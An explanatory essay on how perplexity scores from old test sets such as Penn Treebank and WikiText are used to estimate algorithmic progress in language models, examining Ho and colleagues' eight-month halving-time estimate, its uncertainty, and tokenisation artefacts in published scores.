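# Noisy benchmark data and the measurement of long-run progress in language models

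## Perplexity, long-lived test sets and compute efficiency

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Researchers usually score a model by how much probability it assigns to the words that actually come next in text it has not trained on. This score is called perplexity, and lower is better. A few test texts have been used for so long that their published scores form a record of the field, and some researchers have used that record to estimate how fast training methods improve. In the best-known estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given score has halved roughly every eight months since 2012.

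An estimate of this kind needs scores from different years to measure the same thing, and often they do not quite do so. For example, *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) introduced WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and reported a test perplexity of 80.8 for its best model. Less than three years later, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported 18.34 for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. These two scores alone do not show how much of the difference comes from better methods.

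Some of it surely is, but GPT-2 had 1,542 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) against 21 million for the 2016 model, and it had learned from far more text, so greater computation accounts for part of the gain. The evaluations also differed. The 2016 model had trained on WikiText-2's own training articles, while GPT-2 had no training on the benchmark. Radford and colleagues also ran the test text through what they called "invertible de-tokenizers", programs that undo some of the dataset's formatting quirks, before testing GPT-2 on it. The two perplexities alone cannot show how much each difference contributed.

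### Loss and perplexity

A token is the unit of text that a model predicts. It can be a word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte. For each token in the test text, the model reads the tokens before it and gives a probability to every possible next one. The cross-entropy loss is the average, over all $T$ tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed:

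$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is $e^L$. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which presents a benchmark that measures perplexity across hundreds of kinds of text, credits the measure to a 1977 paper by Frederick Jelinek and colleagues. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, and its loss is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0.

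The 2016 perplexity of 80.8 corresponds to a loss of 4.39 and GPT-2's 18.34 to a loss of 2.91, a difference of 1.48. Equal ratios of perplexity correspond to equal differences in loss. Going from 80 to 40 lowers the loss by 0.69, and so does going from 20 to 10, although the first drop is four times as large on a chart of raw perplexities. A ten per cent cut in perplexity lowers the loss by about 0.105 from any starting point. Studies of long trends therefore use the loss.

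Since the loss is an average per token, two perplexities are comparable only if both groups cut the text into the same tokens.

### From loss to compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For most language models it is roughly $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

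More compute buys a lower loss in a fairly regular way, and a formula for that regularity is a scaling law. Ho and colleagues start from one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The constants come from fitting the formula to the losses of real models.

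Algorithmic progress occurs when a later model reaches the same loss with less training compute than the formula predicts an earlier model would have needed. The name is a little misleading, since it covers better training data as well as better algorithms. Effective compute expresses the gain as if it were extra hardware, by multiplying the actual training compute by the efficiency gained since some reference year. If methods have become eight times as efficient since then, a run of $10^{21}$ FLOP has an effective compute of $8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

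The halving time is the time in which algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a fixed score. Many papers call the same quantity the doubling time of effective compute. A halving time of $m$ months means a yearly efficiency gain of $2^{12/m}$, which is about 2.8-fold for eight months, 2-fold for twelve months and 1.4-fold for two years. Over a decade, an eight-month halving time multiplies efficiency by about 33,000 and a twelve-month one by about 1,000.

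Forecasters care about the halving time because it tells them how much capability a given stock of chips will buy in future. In an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho, first author of the paper that made the eight-month estimate, lists several debates that depend on it, including when AI will match people across most kinds of work and whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement. Policy analysts have a more immediate use for it, because it affects how long a dangerous capability stays too expensive for people with small budgets. Suppose a model takes $10^{25}$ FLOP to train today. Three years from now, an equally good one would take about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP if the halving time is eight months, and about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$, roughly eight times as much, if it is two years.

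### The three test sets

The eight-month estimate rests on scores from Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103.

The Penn Treebank began as a resource for studying grammar. Its makers selected 2,499 of 98,732 *Wall Street Journal* stories and annotated their syntax. The catalogue entry for *Treebank-3* (Marcus, Santorini and colleagues, 1999) describes the result as a million words of 1989 material. A preliminary release came out in December 1992.

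Language modellers use a heavily simplified version with no capital letters or punctuation, and with every number replaced by the letter N. It keeps only the 10,000 most frequent words and replaces the rest, about one word in twenty, with a marker for "unknown", so models don't have to predict most of the rare words in ordinary writing. Most of this preparation is older than the 2010 paper by Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues that Merity and colleagues credit for it. *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Language Modeling* (Chelba and Jelinek, 1998) already used a 10,000-word vocabulary and the same division of the text, with 929,564 words for training and 82,430 for testing. *Probabilistic top-down parsing and language modeling* (Roark, 2001) describes the removal of punctuation and the replacement of numbers in Chelba and Jelinek's copy. Mikolov, Kombrink and colleagues themselves wrote in *Extensions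 of Recurrent Neural Network Language Model* (2011) that their processing was exactly the same as that of earlier researchers.

Nobody seems to have chosen the Treebank test set to measure progress over decades. Chelba and Jelinek used the Treebank "for convenience", and their parser processed about 200 words a minute, which limited them to a million words of training text.

Merity and colleagues built the WikiText sets in 2016 because they found Penn Treebank too small and too unlike real writing. They took the 28,595 articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated Good or Featured, removed sections that were mostly lists, and kept capitals, punctuation and numbers. They replaced words that occurred fewer than three times with a marker for unknown words. WikiText-103 has all the training articles, about 103 million tokens, and WikiText-2 has 600 of those articles. Both sets use the same 60 articles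 for validation (the text on which developers tune a model) and another 60 for the final test.

| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | *Wall Street Journal*, 1989 | Wikipedia | Wikipedia |
| Standard preparation | largely in place by 1998 | 2016 | 2016 |
| Training tokens | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 |
| Test tokens | 82,431 | 245,569 | 245,569 |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 33,278 | 267,735 |
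| Share of tokens marked unknown | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The counts in the table come from Merity and colleagues, and other sources differ on some of them. Ho and colleagues give the typical vocabulary for WikiText-2 as about 22,000, while the dataset's own paper and the dataset page of Salesforce, the company that released WikiText, both give 33,278. If the lower figure is a mistake, it probably matters little, because vocabulary size is used only in a side check of the eight-month estimate.

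The disagreement over the size of Penn Treebank is more instructive. The Salesforce page lists 78,669 tokens in the test text, some 3,800 fewer than the paper does, most likely because only one count includes end-of-line markers. Calculating perplexity involves dividing the total log loss by the number of tokens, so the choice of count affects the result. A model with a perplexity of 80 on the longer count would have a perplexity of about 99 if the same total were divided by the shorter count.

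A model can score differently on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 even though they share the same test articles. According to Merity and colleagues, the two versions differ only in vocabulary, which determines which words are replaced by the unknown marker. Yet Radford and colleagues report that the smallest GPT-2 has a perplexity of 29.41 on WikiText-2 and 37.50 on WikiText-103. Since the model and articles are the same, the second figure must be more than a quarter higher because of how the text was prepared or scored. The largest GPT-2 instead has a lower perplexity on WikiText-103 (17.48) than on WikiText-2 (18.34).

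### Why studies of long trends use old test sets

Despite these problems, the sets are very useful because almost any language model can get a meaningful score on them. Penn Treebank perplexities span two decades without reaching a floor or a ceiling. Chelba and Jelinek reported 167.14 for a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. Mikolov and colleagues got 123 from a recurrent neural network in 2011, Merity and colleagues got 70.9 in 2016, and the largest GPT-2 scored 35.76 in 2019. As losses, these are 5.12, 4.81, 4.26 and 3.58.

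Tests that count right answers have a floor and a ceiling. A weak model scores no better than a guesser, or scores zero if there is nothing to guess from, so its score doesn't show how weak it is. The test is saturated when the leading models all score too high for it to separate them. Models can move from the floor to the ceiling quickly. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a chart on which models went from 33% on PhD-level science questions, close to the guessing rate, to an expert-level 70% within 15 months. A recurrent network from 2012 would do no better than guessing on these questions, so adding it to the chart would not usefully measure how far models have improved since then.

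Saturation is also common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines 60 language-model benchmarks and finds nearly half of them saturated, with a higher rate among the older ones. Many benchmarks also have few results over time. Of 1,318 language benchmarks with at least one published result, only 661 have results from three or more points in time, according to figures in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by joining short-lived benchmarks into a single scale. For the years before about 2020, though, most of the available data is perplexity on the old test sets. Perplexity is also well suited to measuring long-run progress because scaling laws predict its logarithm.

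### Random noise and drift

Errors in the old scores can distort a trend in two quite different ways. Suppose a different group measures the perplexity of the same unchanged model every year for ten years. The model's true perplexity under a fixed procedure is 40.

In one version of the story, each group has its own small habits, and the results scatter randomly between 38 and 42. A line through the ten points will be close to flat, and it will tend to get flatter with more groups. This random noise makes the slope less certain, and a short or sparse record can still show a trend by chance, but the noise doesn't bias the slope in either direction.

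Now suppose instead that each year's customary procedure is slightly more lenient than the last and lowers the reported figure by 2%. The series goes 40, 39.2, 38.4 and so on, reaching about 33 after ten years. Because of this drift, a reader who had only the published scores would see a steady decline and take it for progress. More data makes the problem worse in a way, because the estimate becomes more precise while staying wrong. Drift can also run the other way and hide real progress, if procedures get stricter.

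A single change in practice can have the same effect as a gradual one if most of the early papers follow the old practice and most of the later papers follow the new one.

Magnusson and colleagues list five things to control in a fair comparison of perplexities: leakage of test text into the training data, the order of the training data, the size of the test sample, the vocabulary, and the format of the model's input. Data order and sample size look mostly like sources of noise, since there is no obvious reason for them to favour later models. The other three are more worrying because training sets have grown from a million words to large parts of the web, which gives test text more chances to leak in, and vocabularies and input formats have changed with fashion. Ho and colleagues note that researchers may have moved to more favourable evaluation schemes over the years, but they had to work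 largely from published papers, which often left out the details needed to check.

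## Estimating compute savings from a decade of published scores

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick one score and see how much less compute later models need to reach it. Ho and colleagues tried this in an appendix to the paper that gave the eight-month estimate. They took the perplexity of Megatron-LM, a language model from Nvidia, found later models with roughly the same perplexity and a known training compute, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The fitted line implied that the compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months. The halving time was 16.6 months for matching ALiBi, a model with a new way of encoding word positions.

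Both figures are well over eight months, but Ho and colleagues gave them little weight. Each line is based on about half a dozen models, because few later papers match an old score and also report enough to calculate the compute. The result also depends on the reference score. In their March 2024 preprint, they got 14.9 months at Megatron-LM's level, 5.9 at GPT-2's, and 6.9 at that of Gopher, a large DeepMind model from 2021. Ho and colleagues later applied the method to newer models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, again only to check another estimate.

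### Easy and hard reference scores

The problem is clearest in image classification. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated halving times for five levels of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs:

| Accuracy to reach | 60% | 70% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time in months | 7.72 | 7.46 | 6.71 | 5.35 | 0.67 |

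The longest halving time is more than ten times the shortest. Most of that spread comes from the final column, 88%, which was slightly above what the best models of the time achieved without extra training data. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes by less than a third.

Epoch AI explains in its summary of the work why the estimated savings depend on the target score. Old methods can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. But old methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a target close to the best current score, which makes the saving from new methods look enormous.

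An earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used a fairly easy target, the accuracy of the 2012 network AlexNet (about 63%), and found a halving time of 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu think the easy target is one reason that halving time is so long. It can't be the only one, because their own estimate for a similar accuracy is under eight months. They also point out that Hernandez and Brown re-implemented the old networks with modern software, which may have made the old methods look better than they were.

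To avoid choosing a target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a single formula to all the scores in their dataset and calculated the halving time from its parameters. Their estimate was about nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. In a blog post, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Anson Ho says this effectively averages over different targets. He adds that the approach needs a lot of data, which is seldom available, and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. He and his colleagues nevertheless used it for language models.

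### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho and colleagues begin with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which the date plays no part. They then suppose that progress makes a model behave as if it had more parameters and more training data than it really has. Effective parameters and effective data both grow exponentially with the publication date $Y$, starting from a reference year $Y_0$:

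$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

Here $g_N$ and $g_D$ are yearly growth rates. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law in place of $N$ and $D$ gives

$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}} t} + B D^{-\beta} e^{-\beta_{\text{year}} t}$$

where $t = Y - Y_0$ is the number of years since the reference year, $\alpha_{\text{year}} = \alpha g_N$ and $\beta_{\text{year}} = \beta g_D$. Fitting this to published scores means finding the values that best reproduce each model's loss from its parameter count, its training data and its date.

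The yearly terms include the effect of anything that lowered the loss over time for models of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Better architectures, cleaner training text and a drift towards more lenient evaluation would all lower it, and the formula can't separate their effects.

The version that Ho and colleagues preferred fits a separate $A$ and $B$ for each of the three test sets but uses the same exponents and yearly terms for all of them. Penn Treebank scores can then help to estimate the trend even though losses on Penn Treebank and WikiText differ in level. For a model of given size, data and date, the fitted data term is about 21% larger on Penn Treebank than on WikiText-103.

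They also set $E$, the loss that no amount of scale would remove, to zero, because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. This is a strange assumption about text, but it seems to have little effect on the halving time. When they included $E$, the median fell from 6.1 months to 5.4.

The definition of $D$ makes more difference. Ho and colleagues used the number of tokens in the training set, but training compute depends on the number of tokens the model processes. The two are equal for a model trained on its data once, but some papers in the dataset report 100 to 1,000 passes over the same text. When Ho and colleagues counted every token processed, the median halving time fell to 3.0 months, with a 95% range of 0.9 to 22. They considered this a poor measure because a model learns less from each additional pass over the same text, and they kept training set size for simplicity.

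Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler formula that leaves out $N$ and $D$ and relates loss to total compute. It gave halving times of one to five months, which they did not believe. A formula with only compute in it predicts the same loss for a model with a trillion parameters and a trillion training tokens as for a model with one parameter and $10^{24}$ tokens. Real models need a reasonable amount of both, and the ratio of parameters to training tokens varies by more than five orders of magnitude across the models in the dataset.

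### Choosing among ninety versions

The formula can take many other forms. Progress could act only on parameters or only on data. Each test set could have its own rate of progress, transformers could have their own exponents, or the exponents could change over the years. Ho and colleagues fitted 15 forms, each with six strengths of regularisation (a penalty that pulls uncertain coefficients towards zero), for a total of 90 versions.

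They compared the versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means removing one language model from the dataset, fitting the formula to the rest, predicting the removed model's loss, and repeating this for every model. A version that merely fits quirks of the data will predict the removed models' losses badly.

The preferred version had a mean squared error of about 0.048, so its typical error was about 0.22 in loss, or roughly 25% in perplexity. It accounted for about 91% of the variation in the held-out scores, though much of that variation comes from the huge differences in scale between models.

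A better test of the yearly terms is to remove them. A version with the same separate constants for each test set, but no progress over time, had an error of about 0.064. A model's date clearly helps to predict its score, even after accounting for its size and data.

The scores are much less informative about how the models improved. Allowing progress only in the use of parameters gave errors of 0.046 to 0.047, and allowing it only in the use of data gave errors of 0.047 to 0.050. Allowing both kinds of progress did about equally well. This is unsurprising, because newer models tend both to have more parameters and to be trained on more data.

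The preferred version did not have the lowest error. A version with a separate rate of progress for each test set had an error of 0.042, and one with separate exponents for transformers had an error of 0.044. Ho and colleagues chose theirs partly because it has fewer parameters than the best performer and gives a single halving time. That is a sensible reason, but it means cross-validation eliminated some formulas and was not enough to select one.

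### From fitted parameters to a halving time

Effective data doubles when $e^{g_D T}$ equals 2. Since $g_D = \beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, the time this takes is

$$T_D = \frac{\ln 2}{g_D} = \frac{\beta}{\beta_{\text{year}}} \ln 2$$

and likewise $T_N = (\alpha/\alpha_{\text{year}}) \ln 2$ for parameters. Training compute is about $6ND$, so effective compute is about $6 N_{\text{eff}} D_{\text{eff}}$ and its growth rate is the sum of the other two, $g_C = g_N + g_D$. The halving time for compute follows from

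$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

The published values are 0.083 for the parameter exponent $\alpha$, 0.030 for the data exponent $\beta$, −0.001 for $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ and 0.038 for $\beta_{\text{year}}$. They give

$$g_D = \frac{0.038}{0.030} \approx 1.267, \qquad g_N = \frac{-0.001}{0.083} \approx -0.012, \qquad g_C \approx 1.255$$

and $\ln 2 / 1.255$ is about 0.55 years, or 6.6 months.

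With a data exponent of 0.030, doubling the training data shrinks the data term of the loss by about 2.1%. A year of progress shrinks it by about 3.7%, as much as 1.8 doublings of data would. Because extra data reduces the loss so slowly in this fit, a modest yearly improvement translates into a large saving of compute.

Nearly all the estimated progress is in the use of data. Taken literally, the parameter figures mean that models have become very slightly worse at using their parameters, at a rate that would halve their efficiency in 57 years. Other versions of the model also predicted well, so it would be unwise to conclude that researchers learned only to use data better and nothing about using parameters. Erdil and Besiroglu got nearly the opposite result for images, where most of the progress was in the use of compute and the gain in the use of data was not statistically significant.

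The calculation does not account for how well a developer divides compute between parameters and data. To check whether this mattered, Ho and colleagues found the best division for one compute budget and for twice that budget, and calculated how much the loss fell between the two. They then estimated how long algorithmic progress would take to lower the loss by the same amount. The median estimate was again 6.1 months.

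### The published estimates and their uncertainty

The 6.1-month halving time is the median of 100 bootstrap estimates. For each estimate, Ho and colleagues drew a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all, and calculated a halving time from it. The middle 90% of the estimates ran from 3.3 to 11.3 months.

The 6.1 figure probably differs from the 6.6 calculated above mainly because the halving time is a ratio of uncertain quantities, and the median of such a ratio need not equal the ratio of the central values. Rounding cannot explain most of the difference, because it can move the 6.6 only between about 6.4 and 6.9.

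The bootstrap interval doesn't include uncertainty about the formula itself. To include it, Ho and colleagues pooled the bootstrap results from nearly all the structures, using the regularisation that predicted best for each. The median rose to 7.5 months and the interval widened to between 1.7 and 22.5 months. The paper's main text calls this a 95% interval, but the abstract and an appendix give it as 90%. Another appendix has a wider range of 0.9 to 24.6 months, which must be the 95% interval.

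| Estimate by Ho and colleagues | Halving time (months) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Preferred formula with $E$ included | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 |
| Preferred formula, allowing for similar results within a paper | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 |
| Structures pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 |
| Matching Megatron-LM's score | 11.7 | none given |
| Matching ALiBi's score | 16.6 | none given |

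"About eight months" is therefore the pooled median, rounded. The preprint had the same headline figure, although the preferred formula gave 8.4 months in that version.

The pooled interval is very wide. A halving time of 22.5 months means that efficiency improves by about 45% a year, and one of 1.7 months means that it improves more than 130-fold a year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end. The slow end deserves more attention, especially since the direct comparisons suggest slower progress. Ho and colleagues correctly note that 11.7 and 16.6 months fall within the pooled interval, but both fall outside the interval for the preferred formula.

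The direct comparisons don't prove the formula wrong. They cover only a few years and a few models, and a 2022 model that happens to match Megatron-LM was not necessarily built to do so with as little compute as possible. If it used more than it needed, progress looks slower than it was. Still, these are the only estimates in the paper that compare real models at equal scores without assuming a scaling law, and they are about one and a half to two times the pooled median.

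It is also unclear whether the trend differs from zero. Ho and colleagues write that neither yearly term is individually significant at the 5% level. The parameter term's 90% interval, −0.032 to 0.017, includes zero, which is consistent with that statement. But the data term's 90% interval, 0.017 to 0.082, is above zero, so the statement may be left over from the preprint, where a 95% interval started just below zero.

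The sum of the two terms is easier to estimate than either term alone. When a resampled dataset gives a higher value for one, it tends to give a lower value for the other, because the fit can attribute the same improvement to either parameters or data. The sum of the two yearly terms was positive in 94.9% of 1,000 resamples. In the other 5.1%, it was at or below the line that Ho and colleagues drew for zero progress.

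That line is only approximate, because the halving time depends on each yearly term divided by its exponent. If a resample gives −0.06 for the parameter term and 0.05 for the data term, the sum is negative, but with the published exponents effective compute grows at a rate of $-0.06/0.083 + 0.05/0.030$, or about 0.94 a year, which is substantial progress. So the 5.1% probably overestimates how often the resamples show no progress in compute efficiency, though it is a fair indication of how loosely the scores constrain the fit.

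None of these intervals accounts for errors shared by every version of the formula. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises the possibility of one such error, because developers may choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

### The 22,000-fold gain

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 7.5 months, it halves 14.4 times in the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a reduction by a factor of $2^{14.4}$, or about 22,000. Ho and colleagues therefore write that better algorithms improved performance over that period as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

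The estimated compute savings depend heavily on the halving time. The preferred formula's halving time of 6.1 months would give a factor of about 210,000. The factor ranges from 28 at the slow end of the pooled interval to more than $10^{19}$ at the fast end.

Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and warn that no gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, appears in their data. Such a gain was unlikely to appear, because observing it directly would require a 2014 model that used 22,000 times as much compute as a 2023 model with the same score, and early researchers did not have compute budgets that large. The middle 80% of the models with known compute used from about $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, so a single comparison would have to span almost that entire range.

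But the missing comparison matters, because an innovation can be worth more at one scale than another. Ho and colleagues mention that older architectures can be more efficient than the transformer in small models, and that some recent methods may bring little or no benefit at that scale. They say their work gives no compelling evidence that an extremely small model trained with every modern improvement can match a much larger one.

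In his blog post, Ho distinguishes two questions that people often conflate: how much extra compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, and how much less compute better 2024 methods would need to match a 2020 model. The first number will be larger if the benefits of new methods grow with scale. The fitted formula gives the same number for both because it multiplies effective parameters and data by the same factors at every scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 commentary, draws on experiments that retrained models with old and new methods to argue that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact of this kind of scale dependence.

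Ho and colleagues compared the algorithmic gain with the growth in actual computing power, which they put at about a million-fold since 2014, and concluded that computing power contributed more. Their arithmetic is rather loose, because the doubling time they cite for training compute, roughly six months, gives about 260,000-fold over nine years. That is well above an algorithmic gain of 22,000-fold, but close to the 210,000-fold gain that their preferred halving time implies.

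Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to compare the contributions of algorithms and scale. This technique introduces the differences between two models in every possible order and averages the effect of each on predicted loss. It attributes about a third of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-2 to algorithms, but only 7% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. Over all their comparisons, they put the share of algorithms at 5 to 40% and the share of greater scale at 60 to 95%, and they say that this only weakly supports the conclusion that compute mattered more.

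### How much of the gain came from the transformer

The largest innovation in the period was probably the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all later language models use. A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can access any earlier token directly.

To estimate the value of the transformer, Ho and colleagues added a parameter to their formula, a constant between 0 and 1 that multiplies the predicted loss of every transformer. They fitted the formula to 103 transformers and 127 other models. They estimated that a transformer's loss is about 5.4% lower than that of another model with the same date, size and training data, with a 90% interval of 3.8 to 6.9%.

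They then calculated how much more compute a different architecture would need to make up the 5.4%. The median estimate was 9.6 times as much for a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. This is the transformer's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement from one innovation. At $10^{22}$ FLOP the gain was 8.4. A small change in loss again corresponds to a large change in compute, because the fitted loss falls slowly with scale.

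On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 9.6 is about 23% of the total algorithmic gain since 2014, or around two years of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of only 1.25 to 1.6 from the 2022 scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which gave developers a better way to divide compute between parameters and data.

The transformer estimate is less certain than its interval implies. Three of the other formulas gave notably larger gains. In the preferred formula, the published central values (exponents of 0.117 and 0.018, yearly terms of −0.048 and 0.052) imply a halving time of about 3.4 months for progress apart from the transformer, roughly half of the 6.6 months without the transformer parameter. One would expect a longer halving time, because the new parameter accounts for some of the improvement previously attributed to the yearly terms. The data probably allow the exponents and yearly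 terms to change a lot with little effect on how well the formula predicts.

Ho and colleagues tried to measure the remaining progress more directly by removing all the transformers and fitting the formula to the other models. This left about half the data, and the 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative halving time means that methods got worse. Because the interval includes both negative and positive values, we cannot tell from the older architectures alone whether there was any progress.

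## How tokenisation and text preparation change a score

Ho and colleagues collected what they call token-level perplexities from papers that split text into tokens in different ways. Most early models predicted whole words, while GPT-2 and most later models predict sub-words, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones. Since perplexity is an average per token, switching to sub-words can lower a published score even if the newer model predicts the text no better.

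### Converting between sub-words, words and bytes

A language model's total loss on a test text is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the whole text, however the text is split into tokens. Perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token, so if two models assign the text the same probability, the one that splits it into more tokens has the lower perplexity. For this reason, *GPT-SW3* (2023), which presents a model for the Nordic languages, divides the total loss by the number of characters instead.

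To get a word perplexity from a sub-word perplexity, multiply the sub-word loss by the average number of sub-words per word, $r$, and take the exponential:

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{word}} = e^{\,r L_{\text{sub}}} = (\text{PPL}_{\text{sub}})^{r}$$

Suppose a model has a sub-word perplexity of 20 on a text with 1.2 sub-words per word. Its loss is about 3.00 per sub-word and 1.2 times that, or about 3.59, per word, which gives a word perplexity of about 36. A word-based model with a perplexity of 36 on the same text would be equally good, but anyone who saw only 20 and 36 would think it much worse.

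Another option is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on any model's vocabulary. Researchers usually express the result in bits:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L_{\text{sub}}}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{sub-words}}{\text{bytes}}$$

Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024), a tutorial, calculates bits per byte for GPT-2 on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia dump. GPT-2's tokeniser produces 0.290 tokens per byte, and the average loss on a sample of the file is 2.43, which gives 1.02 bits per byte. The units are easy to mix up. In a shorter example, the same tutorial gives 0.10 bits per byte instead of the correct 0.84 because of an extra division by eight.

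The number of sub-words per word depends on both the tokeniser and the text. Each ratio below is a sub-word count from one of four sources divided by the original word count. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) gives a count for a tokeniser with about 33,000 tokens, and *Megatron-LM* (2019) gives one for its own model. Magnusson and colleagues give the counts for GPT-NeoX-20B's tokeniser, which cover the validation and test texts together. Taylor and McCoy, who proposed a normalised benchmark in 2025, give the counts for Llama 3 and Mixtral, two recent families of open models.

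| Tokeniser | Text | Sub-words per word | Word perplexity if sub-word perplexity is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-scale Transformer | WikiText-103 | 1.06 | 24 |
| Megatron-LM | WikiText-103 | 1.10 | 27 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | WikiText-103 | 1.15 | 31 |
| Llama 3 | WikiText-2 | 1.18 | 34 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Penn Treebank | 1.23 | 40 |
| Mixtral | WikiText-2 | 1.34 | 55 |

A "word" here is a unit in the dataset's own tokenisation, so a comma in WikiText counts as one.

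Several influential papers convert sub-word losses to a common unit. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, divides the total loss by the number of what it calls canonical units, usually characters, bytes or words. *Megatron-LM* divides by the 245,566 original tokens of the WikiText-103 test set rather than by the 270,329 sub-words its model predicts. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* also converts its WikiText-103 results to words, but it gives sub-word perplexities on two other datasets because all the models it compares there share a tokeniser.

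Not everyone converts sub-word perplexity to word perplexity. According to Skeptric, the documentation of Hugging Face, whose software many researchers use to run language models, gives GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2 as an average over sub-words. This can make the score considerably lower. GPT-2's word perplexity of 17.48 on WikiText-103 would be about 13.4 per sub-word at Megatron-LM's ratio of sub-words to words.

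Converting sub-word perplexity to word perplexity is slightly unfair to sub-word models, because the result is somewhat higher than the true word perplexity. A tokeniser always splits a given sentence in the same way, but the model also gives some probability to other sub-word sequences that spell the same sentence. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) notes that this probability is lost and that summing over all possible sequences would be infeasible.

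### The 30% gain from a sub-word vocabulary

In their list of inconsistencies between evaluations, Ho and colleagues write that a sub-word vocabulary can reduce perplexity by about 30% in an otherwise unchanged model. By their estimate of roughly 10% a year, that equals more than three years of algorithmic progress. The figure comes from an experiment in *Language Models with Transformers* (Wang, Li and Smola, 2019), and that paper suggests an explanation other than better prediction.

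Wang and colleagues started from a strong LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that can retain information over long stretches of text. They replaced its word vocabulary with the sub-word vocabulary of either BERT or the first GPT, two transformers from 2018, and largely kept the other settings. The test perplexities were:

| Vocabulary | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | Average drop from the word-based LSTM |
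|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, about 30,000 sub-words | 38.04 | 42.25 | 17.8 |
| GPT, about 40,000 sub-words | 44.92 | 49.77 | 10.6 |

In both rows, adding the average drop to the average score gives a perplexity of about 57.9 for the word-based LSTM. Perplexity therefore falls by about 31% with BERT's vocabulary and 18% with GPT's, so the 30% figure describes the larger reduction.

But the new scores are per sub-word and the old ones are per word. Wang and colleagues did not convert them, and say in a footnote that perplexities with sub-word and word vocabularies are not comparable. The gain disappears if BERT's tokeniser produces about 1.10 sub-words per word on these texts, or if GPT's produces about 1.05. All but one of the ratios in the earlier table are at least 1.10. At the 1.23 that GPT-NeoX-20B's tokeniser produces on Penn Treebank, the score of 38.04 would become a word perplexity of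 about 87, far worse than the original LSTM's.

BERT's and GPT's tokenisers may have lower ratios than that, so we can't conclude that the sub-words made the LSTM worse. But most of the 30% probably comes from the change of unit. The figure is a reasonable guide to the error from mixing the two kinds of score, but poor evidence that sub-words help a model predict text.

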